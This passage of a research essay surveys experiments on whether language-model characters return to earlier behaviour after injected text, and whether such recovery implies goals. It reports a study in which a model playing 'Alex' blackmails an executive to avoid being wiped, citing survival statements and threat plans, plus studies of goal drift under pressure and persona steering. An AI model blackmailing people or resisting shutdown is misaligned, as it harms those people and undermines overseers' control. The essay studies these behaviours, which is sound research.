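A count of exact loops can also miss a return. A text that keeps making the same point in new words counts as having left the loop, although a reader would say it is still stuck. Farid saw something similar when Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, worked on school mathematics problems. At temperatures below 0.6, it reconsidered the same step until it ran out of tokens. Kaplanski's clusters have the opposite fault, because a text can return to its old cluster without resuming anything in particular.

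### A cycle that survives without its earlier copies

Some patterns in text persist even though the model can't see the earlier copies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds, giving them only the latest version each time. The wording soon alternated between two forms, though the researchers had expected it to wander. A sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate kept switching between a "safeguard" that stops senators from "dominating the minority" and a "protection" that stops them from "overpowering" it.

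They scored the alternation by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂).

Here Tᵢ is the version after round i, and d is the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, scaled from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones. Perfect alternation would therefore give τ = 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 on English sentences.

To disturb the cycle, Wang and colleagues altered 5 percent of the text at the end of every round. On longer passages, the score was 0.77 without alterations. It fell to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms, 0.66 when they inserted or deleted words at random, and 0.62 when they swapped words around. The alternation also continued when they picked one of four prompts at random each round and when they rotated the task among four models from three developers.

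The models can't be copying the earlier wording, because the version two rounds back is no longer in the input. Wang and colleagues point out that paraphrasing is reversible. The previous version is a good paraphrase of the current one, and the models give it a high probability. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and required something different from both, it settled into a cycle of three versions. The wording therefore returns because of the models' shared preferences and the task.

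But because the researchers altered the text in every round, the experiment shows only that the cycle persists under repeated disturbance. To test whether it returns after a single disturbance, they would have to alter one version, leave the later ones alone, and check whether the old pair of wordings came back. The drop in the score is also hard to interpret. If the scored versions included the fresh alterations, those alone would have made the texts less alike, even if the model had repaired every one in the next round.

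### When the foreign text takes hold

The copying that should bring back an old sentence can also repeat the inserted one. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, studied models that listen and speak at the same time. They inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into the earlier speech of two such models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, and counted how often it recurred over the next 20 seconds. The more times they inserted it, the more the models said it, and the effect was stronger in PersonaPlex.

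An insertion can therefore start a new pattern instead of letting the old one resume. Kim and colleagues don't report that the models were already in a repetition loop, so the result doesn't show that "purple" could displace an established phrase. In the crater example, one sentence about an uncle competes with ten copies of the sentence about the crater. If the experimenter typed the uncle sentence ten times, the copying heads would have about as much basis for continuing with it as with the crater sentence.

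Kim and colleagues also suppressed repetition without deleting the earlier words. They lowered the score of every word the model had used recently, and separately changed its memory to prevent gibberish. Sustained repetition fell from 90 percent of PersonaPlex's long conversations to 2.5 percent, and from 65 percent of Moshi's to none. The penalty may have worked better than a higher temperature because it lowers the scores of the particular words that copying favours, while a higher temperature raises the odds of every alternative to the loop, including nonsense. However, PersonaPlex and Moshi are different models from GPT-2.

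A pattern can also be easy to leave and hard to re-enter. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) looked for this in correct and hallucinated (plausible but false) answers. He repeatedly sampled answers to 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. For 27 of the prompts, the model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes hallucinated. One of these began with the false claim that the Amazon flows through Europe.

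Akarlar then disturbed the network's internal activity instead of its text. Early in a correct answer, he replaced the activity at one layer with activity from a hallucinated answer to the same prompt. At the most sensitive layer, the answer became a hallucination in 87.5 percent of trials. The reverse replacement corrected the answer in at most 33.3 percent of trials. He concludes that the hallucinated state has a wide basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

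The difference may largely reflect how often the model was wrong to begin with. When Akarlar sampled these prompts again and replaced nothing, only 10.4 percent of the answers were correct. In the two-state model, a process that spends 90 percent of its time in one state must be nine times as likely to enter that state as to leave it. Some of the derailed answers might therefore have gone wrong after any disturbance. Akarlar tested replacements from unrelated prompts only in the correcting direction, where they produced a correct answer 12.5 percent of the time.

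Each condition also had only 24 trials. Replacing the activity at the same layer and single step corrected 29.2 percent of hallucinated answers in one set of trials and 12.5 percent in another.

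## What have injections into language model characters found?

No published experiment appears to have inserted a line into a character's speech to test whether a goal or an attractor brings the character back. Kaplanski used a similar method. In one version of his experiment, a model wrote both sides of a conversation between a curious user and a helpful agent until the program inserted foreign text. But a return to the old cluster wouldn't show that the old speaker was back, because two different speakers can discuss the same topic.

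Other researchers have disturbed models' answers, reasoning, personas and assigned tasks, usually to learn how reliable the models are. Their results suggest that a *trained habit* could also explain the captain's return, besides his aims and the two pages of rough orders. A trained habit is a response that training has made likely whenever a certain kind of text appears. If the training texts often show speakers catching their own mistakes, the network will tend to write a correction after a mistake, whether or not the speaker has any stake in being right.

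The three explanations make different predictions. Deleting the two pages of orders would prevent a return that depends on them, but not one that comes from habit, because a habit is stored in the weights. If the captain has a goal, his response should depend on what the goal requires, so a captain who wants an obedient crew should speak softly when shouting would start a mutiny.

### Errors planted in a model's answer

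In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same mistake either in the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message. When a model's reply to a question about 1 + 1 already read "The answer is 3", the model ended its turn without correcting it, but when the user's message contained those words, the model pointed out that the answer was 2.

Tsui calls the difference a *blind spot* and measures it as

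blind spot = 1 − A(own)/A(user).

A(own) is the share of trials in which the model reaches the right answer despite a mistake in its own reply, and A(user) is the same share when the mistake is in the user's message. A model that recovers from 80 percent of the user's mistakes and 28 percent of its own has a blind spot of 65 percent.

The mistakes included wrong answers to trivial questions and faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open non-reasoning models and was 41.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake, the open models' blind spot shrank by 89.3 percent, so they had been able to correct many of the mistakes they let stand.

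Tsui attributes the blind spot to assistants' training examples. In five collections of such examples, the median example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Further training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76 percent.

A character who wants to give the right answer has the same reason to correct a mistake wherever it appears. People who want to be right can still overlook their own slips, so the result is compatible with such a goal but doesn't require one. Surviving context doesn't easily explain the gap either, because the question and the mistake are the same in both conditions. Habit explains the gap well, because the models had seen few examples of speakers correcting themselves and so rarely did it until a familiar word triggered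 the correction.

If this carries over from arithmetic to fiction, whether the captain recovers may depend on how much self-correction the model saw in training and on whether the planted line is in his dialogue or someone else's. Tsui found a direction in two models' internal activity that tracked whose turn the mistake was in, and shifting the activity along it made the models correct more of their own mistakes. Authorship and position in the conversation always changed together, so the design doesn't show which one matters.

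A planted mistake may also be easier to notice than a real one. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. A character might similarly recover from a line that an experimenter wrote but not from a lapse the model produced itself.

### Sentences removed from a model's reasoning

An experimenter can also disturb a text by removing something, then check whether it comes back. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, did this to the chains of thought that reasoning models write before they act. In their fictional office scenario, an AI called Alex reads the company's email and learns that an executive named Kyle Johnson is having an affair and will wipe Alex at five o'clock. In some runs, Alex tries to blackmail him.

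The researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. They cut the text just before a chosen sentence and let the model continue. If a sentence with similar meaning appeared later, they cut there and tried again. They define a sentence's *resilience* as the number of rounds before its content stopped reappearing.

Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Removing them also made almost no difference to what Alex did. The researchers measured the difference in outcomes with *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and larger the further apart they are. For survival statements it was 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle a threat to expose him,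 had more influence.

If the stated goal were driving the blackmail, either the statement should have come back or the blackmail should have become less common, but neither happened. Macar and colleagues think the survival statements work more like justifications written after the fact. They don't regard this as definitive, because they examined only the text, and an aim could operate inside the network without appearing in it. The remaining context predicts the result more directly, since the emails about the wipe and the affair stayed in the prompt throughout.

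The same study compared ways of inserting a sentence meant to discourage the blackmail, for instance by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other models or other runs changed the rate of blackmail very little. The researchers also had the model continue its own reasoning many times from the point of insertion, then picked a continuation with the desired meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

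In 64.7 percent of the blackmail cases, the model changed its plan right after the handwritten sentence, but the final outcomes stayed almost the same. For example, after the sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model stopped considering Kyle's passcode and turned to his affair instead. Braithwaite's tradition used the term "plasticity" for reaching the same end by a different route.

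However, reasoning of this kind often changes direction, and the comparison doesn't include how often it does so without an insertion, so many of the changes might have happened anyway. A more modest explanation is that the model treats a sentence that doesn't fit as a slip and writes past it, which could be a trained habit. Macar and colleagues describe many of the foreign sentences as incongruous, and say the model ignored them or quickly overwrote them.

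An injected passage that fits its surroundings can have a lasting effect. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions along with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. For each of 40 questions, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, pasted the opening of that reasoning after the question, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. The more of the reasoning they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer.

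The model didn't return to the answer it would otherwise have favoured, even though the hint that caused the error was gone. This would be expected if the surviving context shaped its answer, because the pasted sentences still carried the hint's influence. If the model had a goal of answering correctly, we would expect it to return only if it could tell that the reasoning was skewed, and the bias built up gradually with no obvious false step.

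### Personas that drift

*Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested models playing roles, such as the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, in dialogues of up to about 100 rounds. As the dialogues went on, wording typical of the role became less common and wording typical of the model's default more common. The paper suggests that the growing dialogue dilutes the role's description, so the model has difficulty sustaining the role against what it learned in training.

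The drift is hard to explain by surviving context alone. If earlier lines stabilised a character the way earlier copies sustain a repetition loop, the role should have become more stable as the dialogue accumulated more of the character's own lines. The direction of the drift suggests a trained default, since a captain who lost his roughness in this way would be moving towards the assistant.

The default character isn't stable in every conversation either. *The Assistant Axis* recorded the internal activity of three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights as each played a wide range of roles and as it answered in its default character. The difference between the average activity in these two conditions gave a direction inside the network, and a reply's position along that direction showed how close the model was to its default character.

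The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed near the default during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it when a user discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature.

The researchers also found that the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. They conclude that a reply's position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before.

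If so, a model that has drifted should return to its default when the user asks for a checklist, because a checklist is a job for an assistant. The request would have caused this recovery. The conclusion is uncertain, though, because messages in one conversation tend to share a subject. In a conversation about grief, the latest message is likely to resemble the earlier ones, so some of its apparent influence may come from them.

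A character with the goal of remaining a helpful assistant should resist drifting and come back when the pressure stops. The researchers saw little sign of that resistance, and say that training "only loosely tethers" models to the default. They added a corrective mechanism of their own. At several layers of the network and at every token, it replaced the activity h with

h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the direction towards the default and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10 and v has a length of 1, activity at position 7 moves up to 10, while activity at 12 stays where it is.

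The mechanism is negative feedback with a set point, but it acts in only one direction, like a heater that can't cool. It reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability. But the researchers chose the target and built the correction, so the stability it produced is not evidence that the character had a goal.

A strong enough push inside the network can replace one character with another, as a small pilot in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) found. Asked about a sourdough starter, the original character said it was probably dead. The researchers then pushed the activity at one layer towards the pattern for an anxious novice at every step. At strength 1 the reply hardly changed, at strength 2 the model answered fluently as the novice, and at strength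 4 the text degenerated into repeating the word "totally". Because the push never stopped, the pilot can't show whether the original character would have returned.

*Noise-Driven Persona Formation in Reflexive Neural Language Generation* (Shigemura, 2025) makes a stronger claim about the stability of characters, reporting that three stable personas emerged over 152 rounds in a model started from random text. Because the random text came before any persona existed, no persona could recover from it. The procedure also gave more weight to outputs that matched the initial pattern, which would make that pattern persist regardless of the model. Shigemura devised the measures himself, including a scale from silence to chaos. The study is weak evidence for either a goal or a natural attractor.

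### Does drift have a restoring force?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that conversational drift settles at an equilibrium. They gave models a task with fixed rules, such as writing exactly three bullet points in an academic tone, and added conflicting requests over eight turns. At each turn they measured D, the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a standard of good behaviour, and they found that D didn't keep growing.

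To test for a restoring force, they fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ.

A negative b means that D tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low. The fitted change is zero at D = −a/b, which they take as the equilibrium. They found a negative b in every case and interpreted it as a pull back towards the equilibrium.

But a series of dice rolls gives the same result. The next roll averages 3.5 whatever the last one was, so the average change is −2.5 after a 6 and +2.5 after a 1. The fitted line has a slope of −1 and an "equilibrium" of 3.5, although nothing pulls the die towards 3.5. In general, if successive values are independent and have variance σ², the variance of the change is 2σ². The line accounts for half of that, so R², the share of the variation it explains, is 0.5.

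| Series | Slope b | R² | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 with reminders | −1.25 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 0.49 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with reminders | −1.01 | 0.28 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 0.72 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with reminders | −2.44 | 0.54 | 17.6 |
| Rolls of a fair die | −1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Two of the three series without reminders are almost identical to the die. A slope of −1 means that none of one turn's deviation carries over to the next. Either a very strong restoring force or a process with no memory could produce that slope. The marble in syrup, measured once a minute, would have a slope of about −0.1, because most of its displacement remains a minute later.

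The slope of −2.44 is odd for a different reason. In the fitted equation, each deviation is 1 + b times the one before, so with this slope the deviation would change sign and grow by 44 percent every turn instead of settling down, like the temperature under a thermostat that overcorrects. With only eight turns per conversation, the fits may be too noisy to interpret. They do show that D stayed within limits, but a quantity can stay within limits without anything pulling it back.

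The reminders are a better test because they are deliberate interventions. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was limited to 130 words but wrote 170 and then 160. After the researchers restated the rules, it wrote 125. In a second set of experiments, models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal. Two reminders of the goal raised Llama 3.1 70B's average alignment score from 2.7 to 3.4 out of 5.

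The effect on D is less certain. The reminders lowered average D in the customer experiments but raised the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B in the writing task, and the paper gives very different values of D in different places. All three explanations can account for the cases where reminders worked. The reminder put the instruction back into the recent text, models have a trained habit of following instructions, and a reminder can also help someone who has lost track of a goal.

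### Goals that a prompt assigns

Some experiments give a model an explicit goal and then pressure it to act against that goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. In one version, the *system prompt* (the standing instructions at the start of the text) told the models to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in, while they received news stories and client emails in favour of profit. Another version reversed the two aims. The researchers used the models' share trades to score their drift from the assigned goal, from 0 for no drift to 1 for complete drift.

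When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the model that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" reduced the drift considerably.

Arike and colleagues point out that an agent can stay on course by repeating its early choices, so a model that keeps to its goal under such pressure may just be doing this. The captain may likewise keep to his goal because of the earlier text.

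In their second setting, copying earlier purchases would work against the assigned goal. The system prompt told the model to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to minimising emissions. By then the text contained many examples of the model buying for profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still switched its purchases back every time, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds.

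Claude 3.5 Sonnet's return is better evidence against simple copying than steady behaviour would be, since most of the examples still in the text showed the other behaviour. But the instruction to return was still there too, and either a goal or a trained habit of obeying system prompts would explain why the model followed it.

To find out why other models failed to return, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long filler message, which caused much less drift in nearly every case. When they instead kept the user's messages but replaced the model's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. This suggests that models imitate their own earlier turns, even meaningless ones. Most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

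*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and came closer to a test of recovery. Under the same pressure, with profit as the goal, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then gave them the long record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, presented as their own, and let them continue for 10 more rounds.

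They scored each round by the money held at that moment, so a model could get back to zero:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares)/total money.

A fund with 80 percent in the right shares and 20 percent in the wrong ones scores 0.2.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, continued the drift and generally increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to identify the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

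Some models kept drifting because of what remained in their context. The system prompt still contained the instruction, but 30 rounds of contrary behavior outweighed it. Other models recovered despite those rounds, so copying recent behavior can't explain their recovery.

GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that its budget included the shares it already held. Without that sentence, it may still have been pursuing the goal as it understood it. To score recovery, an observer needs to know what the model took the goal to be, just as Powers's experimenter had to know whether the person meant to keep the cursor on the mark or beside it.

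In a further experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the goal, as Ashby changed the setting of his bath. After a model had pursued profit for 15 rounds, they rewrote the original system prompt to make low emissions the goal and left everything else in place. The text now looked like the record of an agent that had ignored its instructions from the start.

The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on with the old goal, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched when it reasoned first. Copying predicts that a model will carry on, which matches the models that kept the old goal but not those that switched. A model would be expected to switch if the prompt supplied its goal, but also if it had a habit of obeying the prompt.

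Menon and colleagues also tested models with no earlier conduct to copy, giving them one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it had failed to switch goals when the system prompt changed. The Gemini models had switched reliably, but in this test they mostly followed the user.

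A general habit of obeying the system prompt therefore doesn't predict which models return to an assigned goal, but a more specific habit might, such as checking the instructions before each trade. GPT-5.1 did well on all of these tests, and it would have made the same trades whether it had such a habit or a goal.

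## What would make a character's recovery count as evidence of a goal?

A character's recovery is evidence of a goal only if recovery is more likely when the character has a goal than when he doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, expresses this as a ratio:

odds of a goal after recovery = odds before × P(recovery | goal) / P(recovery | no goal).

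Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the ship's captain has a goal, and an experimenter plants one soft sentence in his speech. The captain would go back to shouting 90 percent of the time if he had a goal and, because of the two pages of rough orders, 80 percent of the time even if he didn't. (These rates are invented.) If he recovers, the odds that he has a goal become 1/9 × 90/80 = 1/8, or a probability of about 11 percent.

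Now suppose the captain would recover from another disturbance 60 percent of the time if he had the goal and 10 percent of the time if he didn't. Starting from odds of 1/9, or 10 percent, a single recovery raises the odds to 1/9 × 60/10 = 2/3, or 40 percent. He is less likely to recover from this disturbance than from the earlier one, whether or not he has the goal, but his recovery is much better evidence. It would also multiply a sceptic's odds by six, but a sceptic who started at 1 percent would reach only about 6 percent.

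Ten independent recoveries in the first test would raise the probability of a goal from 10 to 27 percent. Repeating the test with the same sentence and the same two pages would raise it less, because the recoveries aren't independent. After the first few, the observer knows that these pages make shouting very likely, and expects the next recovery whether or not the captain has a goal.

### What does the goal add to the prediction?

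A system with a goal has attractors too, so finding an attractor is not evidence against a goal. *The ground of optimization* describes a team building a house from a blueprint. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders rebuild it, so the finished house is an attractor in the same sense as the bottom of a valley. It is more useful to ask whether assuming a goal helps us predict anything that a simpler description of the pattern doesn't.

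Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned that question into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They considered a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A *device* description predicts the triangle's next move from its last move and the contents of the cell ahead. An *agent* description assumes that the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest route to it. They averaged the predictions of all the descriptions of each kind, so a kind that could fit almost any path gained little support from fitting the actual one. They then applied Bayes' rule, starting from equal odds for the two kinds.

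When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent fell to about four in a billion. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability rose to 99.9 percent. Both paths were orderly, but a simple reactive rule already predicted the circles. Similarly, the rule "write whatever followed these words last time" predicts a repetition loop almost perfectly.

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett did, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature." A captain who only returns to shouting gives no stronger evidence of a goal, since "he goes on talking as before" is at least as simple as "he wants the crew to obey."

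The result depends on which descriptions the observer allows. Describing the system as a device that could memorise a route would have predicted the trip to the balloon just as well. But Orseau and colleagues also note that a purely reactive system can be easier to describe by its goal. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plays well even without looking ahead. Its goal of winning takes far less space to state than the huge list of numbers needed to describe it as a device. So a language model's characters could have goals even though the model only reacts to text.

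*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing. Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction based on wanting cheese gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and a coin flip gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

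Random guessing is too weak a baseline for testing the captain, because any stable pattern can be predicted better than chance. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own output would not be very insightful. With enough possible goals, anything that acts deterministically looks fully directed at performing its own actions. For example, a repetition loop under greedy decoding would get the top score for the goal of repeating its sentence. The captain's supposed goal should therefore concern something other than his words, such as where the ship ends up.

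In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse that seems to want cheese wants that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. The captain's goal is just as unclear. If it is to sound like a gruff sailor, the goal and the pattern predict the same lines, so no disturbance can distinguish them. An experimenter can partly address this by writing down the goal and its predictions before the test. This allows the predictions to fail, but doesn't show that the goal is objectively there.

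### An experiment on the captain

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested recovery by asking models to build a tower of 15 blocks that fell when it reached a certain height. The models could then give up or start again. Except for Google's Gemini models, they ranked in much the same order on readiness to rebuild as on the study's other tasks. But the test had no comparison case without a goal, so it can't show how much models would rebuild just from a habit of following instructions.

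In the same study, Everitt and colleagues gauged persistence by counting how often a model measured a block before settling on its height. The weaker models sometimes got stuck in loops and kept measuring, so a high count could mean either diligence or mere repetition. The researchers reported medians to limit the problem. A test of the captain would need to include a repetition loop for comparison.

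Suppose the proposed goal is to bring the ship into Bergen. The model writes only the captain's lines, and a program with fixed rules works out how the crew and the ship respond. The experimenter can then score the orders by where the ship goes, and score the captain's voice separately. The scorers shouldn't know which runs were disturbed.

For each disturbed run, the experimenter also makes two undisturbed runs from the same start to measure the stochastic floor, as Kaplanski did. The experimenter then makes the same injections into a repetition loop that, when undisturbed, breaks down about as often as the captain's roughness does. A ship's weather log would be another useful comparison, because its clipped phrases form a stable style but no speaker is trying to reach harbour. If the log returns to its style as often as the captain returns to his, the captain's return is weak evidence of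 a goal.

The injections should range from about 10 tokens to several hundred, because at a single length everything might recover or nothing might. At each length, one version should be neutral, such as a passage about lighthouses, to show the effect of the interruption itself. Another should oppose the pattern, such as a speech in which the captain gently asks how everybody feels.

The injected passage has to stay in the model's input for the same number of steps in every condition, so that forgetting the passage isn't mistaken for recovering from it.

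For the captain, the experimenter should also score only lines that the model wrote well after the injection. In Kaplanski's full-history runs, 51 percent moved to a new cluster after a 1,500-token passage and were still there at the end, compared with 32 percent after 2,000 tokens. When he extended the runs by 50 steps, the figures were 53 and 46 percent, so most of the difference disappeared. He attributes about half of the original drop to recording the new cluster right after the injection, when the measured text was mostly the injected passage.

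The experimenter needs fewer runs when the explanations predict very different recovery rates after the disturbance. Telling a recovery rate of 90 percent from one of 80 percent takes about 200 runs in each group, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Telling 60 percent from 10 percent takes about a dozen in each group.

### Changing what the captain's words achieve

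After a planted soft sentence, a character would probably return to shouting at similar rates whether it had a goal or was following a pattern, perhaps 90 percent of the time with a goal and 80 percent with a pattern. A better disturbance would make the goal and the pattern lead to different lines. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

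*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square on a map written as text. When a locked door blocked the way, it picked up the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, it picked up the key in only 17 percent of runs.

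Most, but not all, of the key-collecting therefore depended on what the key was good for. On maps with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, the model collected the key 67 percent of the time. It reached the goal on 71 percent of these maps, compared with 76 percent of identical maps without a key. The model may have learned from games and stories that keys are worth having.

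For the captain, the narrator could announce that the crew will throw the next man who shouts at them overboard. The earlier text still makes shouting likely, but a captain who wants to reach Bergen should lower his voice. Recovery would then mean getting the ship back on course, even though he no longer shouts.

However, the model has probably read many scenes in which a harsh man softens to avoid a mutiny, so it might write one out of habit. A stranger rule would make that less likely. Suppose the helmsman does the opposite of any order containing the word "hard", and the text shows him doing so twice. To turn to starboard, the captain now has to leave out "hard" or order "hard to port". Few stories contain anything like this, and two pages of "hard over" make the wrong order a more likely continuation.

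The captain could still have a goal even if his recovery came from the model's very general habit of writing speakers who solve their problems. That habit would have to include keeping track of what the captain is trying to achieve and choosing words that achieve it. A captain written that way would count as an agent on Kenton and colleagues' rough definition, because he would give different orders if his orders had different effects.

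### Removing the text that carries the pattern

The most informative test for copying is to remove or rewrite the earlier text that carries the pattern. In the crater example, the experimenter would replace the ten copies of the sentence with ten different sentences, leave the remark about the uncle in place, and let the model continue. The old sentence should then stop returning, because the model has no copies left to continue.

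The network has to process the edited text from the beginning, because its stored intermediate values would otherwise preserve the deleted copies. The opening that first led to the crater sentence might also lead to it again. The experimenter can check this by running the edited text without the remark about the uncle.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants need their past replies in ordinary conversations by replacing those replies with a placeholder or one-sentence summaries. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used one method and later asked for a different method. When the model could see its old reply, it carried over a setting that caused a bug in the new code. Without the old reply, it wrote correct code.

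When summaries replaced the model's full earlier replies, another model acting as judge often rated the new answers at least as good. The user's messages still stated the task, so the model could pursue it without the exact wording of its earlier replies.

Summaries could also replace the captain's earlier lines. "The captain ordered a turn to port" records what he did but not how he spoke. If he still returns to shouting, his earlier wording can't be the reason. But the words "captain" and "storm" may be enough to suggest a gruff sailor, so his return to shouting could come from the model's training.

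If the character doesn't return to his earlier behavior after the deletion, the result is still ambiguous, because his goal may have been recorded only in the deleted text. Wiping a thermostat's setting would also stop the room from returning to 20 degrees, but that wouldn't show that the thermostat had never controlled the temperature. A repetition loop doesn't raise this difficulty, because there was no reason to think it had a goal that the deletion might have destroyed.

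The experimenter can reduce the ambiguity by putting the captain's aim and his manner in different parts of the text. The narrator could state in the opening that the captain has promised to reach Bergen by Friday, and the captain's roughness could appear only in the dialogue. The experimenter could then change either one without changing the other.

Menon and colleagues did half of this when they rewrote the goal in the system prompt but left the model's earlier trades in place. Some of the models they tested followed the new goal, and others followed the earlier trades. When they tried a simulated hospital queue, the effect of inherited text seemed to depend heavily on the setting, so a test of the captain should use more than one story. It should also vary how much of the old dialogue remains, because Arike and colleagues found that models drifted further from their assigned goal after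 spending longer on a different one.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the captain.

| Change to the story | Earlier text sustains the pattern | Trained habit | Goal of reaching Bergen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a soft sentence | He shouts again | He shouts again, if captains usually do | He speaks in whatever way gets the ship to Bergen |
| Summarise his rough lines but keep his aim | He stops shouting | He may shout anyway | He still steers for Bergen |
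| Change his destination but keep his rough lines | His orders stay the same | His orders change, if the model tends to follow stated aims | His orders change |
| Make the word "hard" reverse an order | He keeps using it | He probably keeps using it | He drops it or reverses the order |

Summarising his lines separates copying from the other explanations. The reversed order is the best way to separate a goal from a narrow habit.

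### What would the philosophers' repairs require in a text?

The requirement that a system recover on its own energy doesn't help here, since the computer powers every kind of generated text alike.

Nagel's requirement that the variables be independent is hard to apply because the whole state is one text. Sentences meet it too easily because an experimenter can type any sentence next to any other, so the ten crater sentences and the remark about the uncle would qualify. If the variables are instead the captain's aim and his manner, the experimenter can't be sure of changing only one. A man who speaks gently may seem to want different things, so rewriting the captain's manner also changes the evidence from which the network infers his aim.

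The network might have one pattern of activity for the destination and a separate one for the tone of voice. If experimenters found both patterns, they could change the first and check that the second stayed the same.

Powers's test of the controlled variable works better if the story contains something the captain can control. The program that moves the ship can calculate where the ship would go without his orders. If the wind alone would push it 40 degrees off course and it ends up only 4 degrees off, his orders account for the 36-degree difference. A loop that repeated "turn to port" would also steer the ship, but its order wouldn't change when the wind did.

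An experimenter could apply Flint's measures by putting an obstacle in the captain's way or by changing the target with a small edit. Replacing "Bergen" with "Lisbon" in the narrator's opening should change the headings the captain orders, even if the text has never mentioned a heading for either port. The new orders have to follow from the new destination, because an experimenter can also retarget a repetition loop, in a trivial sense, by typing a different sentence enough times.

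If a goal has to be a representation that the system constructs itself, words alone can't show whether the system has one, so researchers have to look inside the network. Bedau's requirement that someone benefit is also hard to test with an injection. A fictional captain gains nothing from reaching Bergen, and if a reader enjoys the story, only the reader benefits.

### What if the captain fails to recover?

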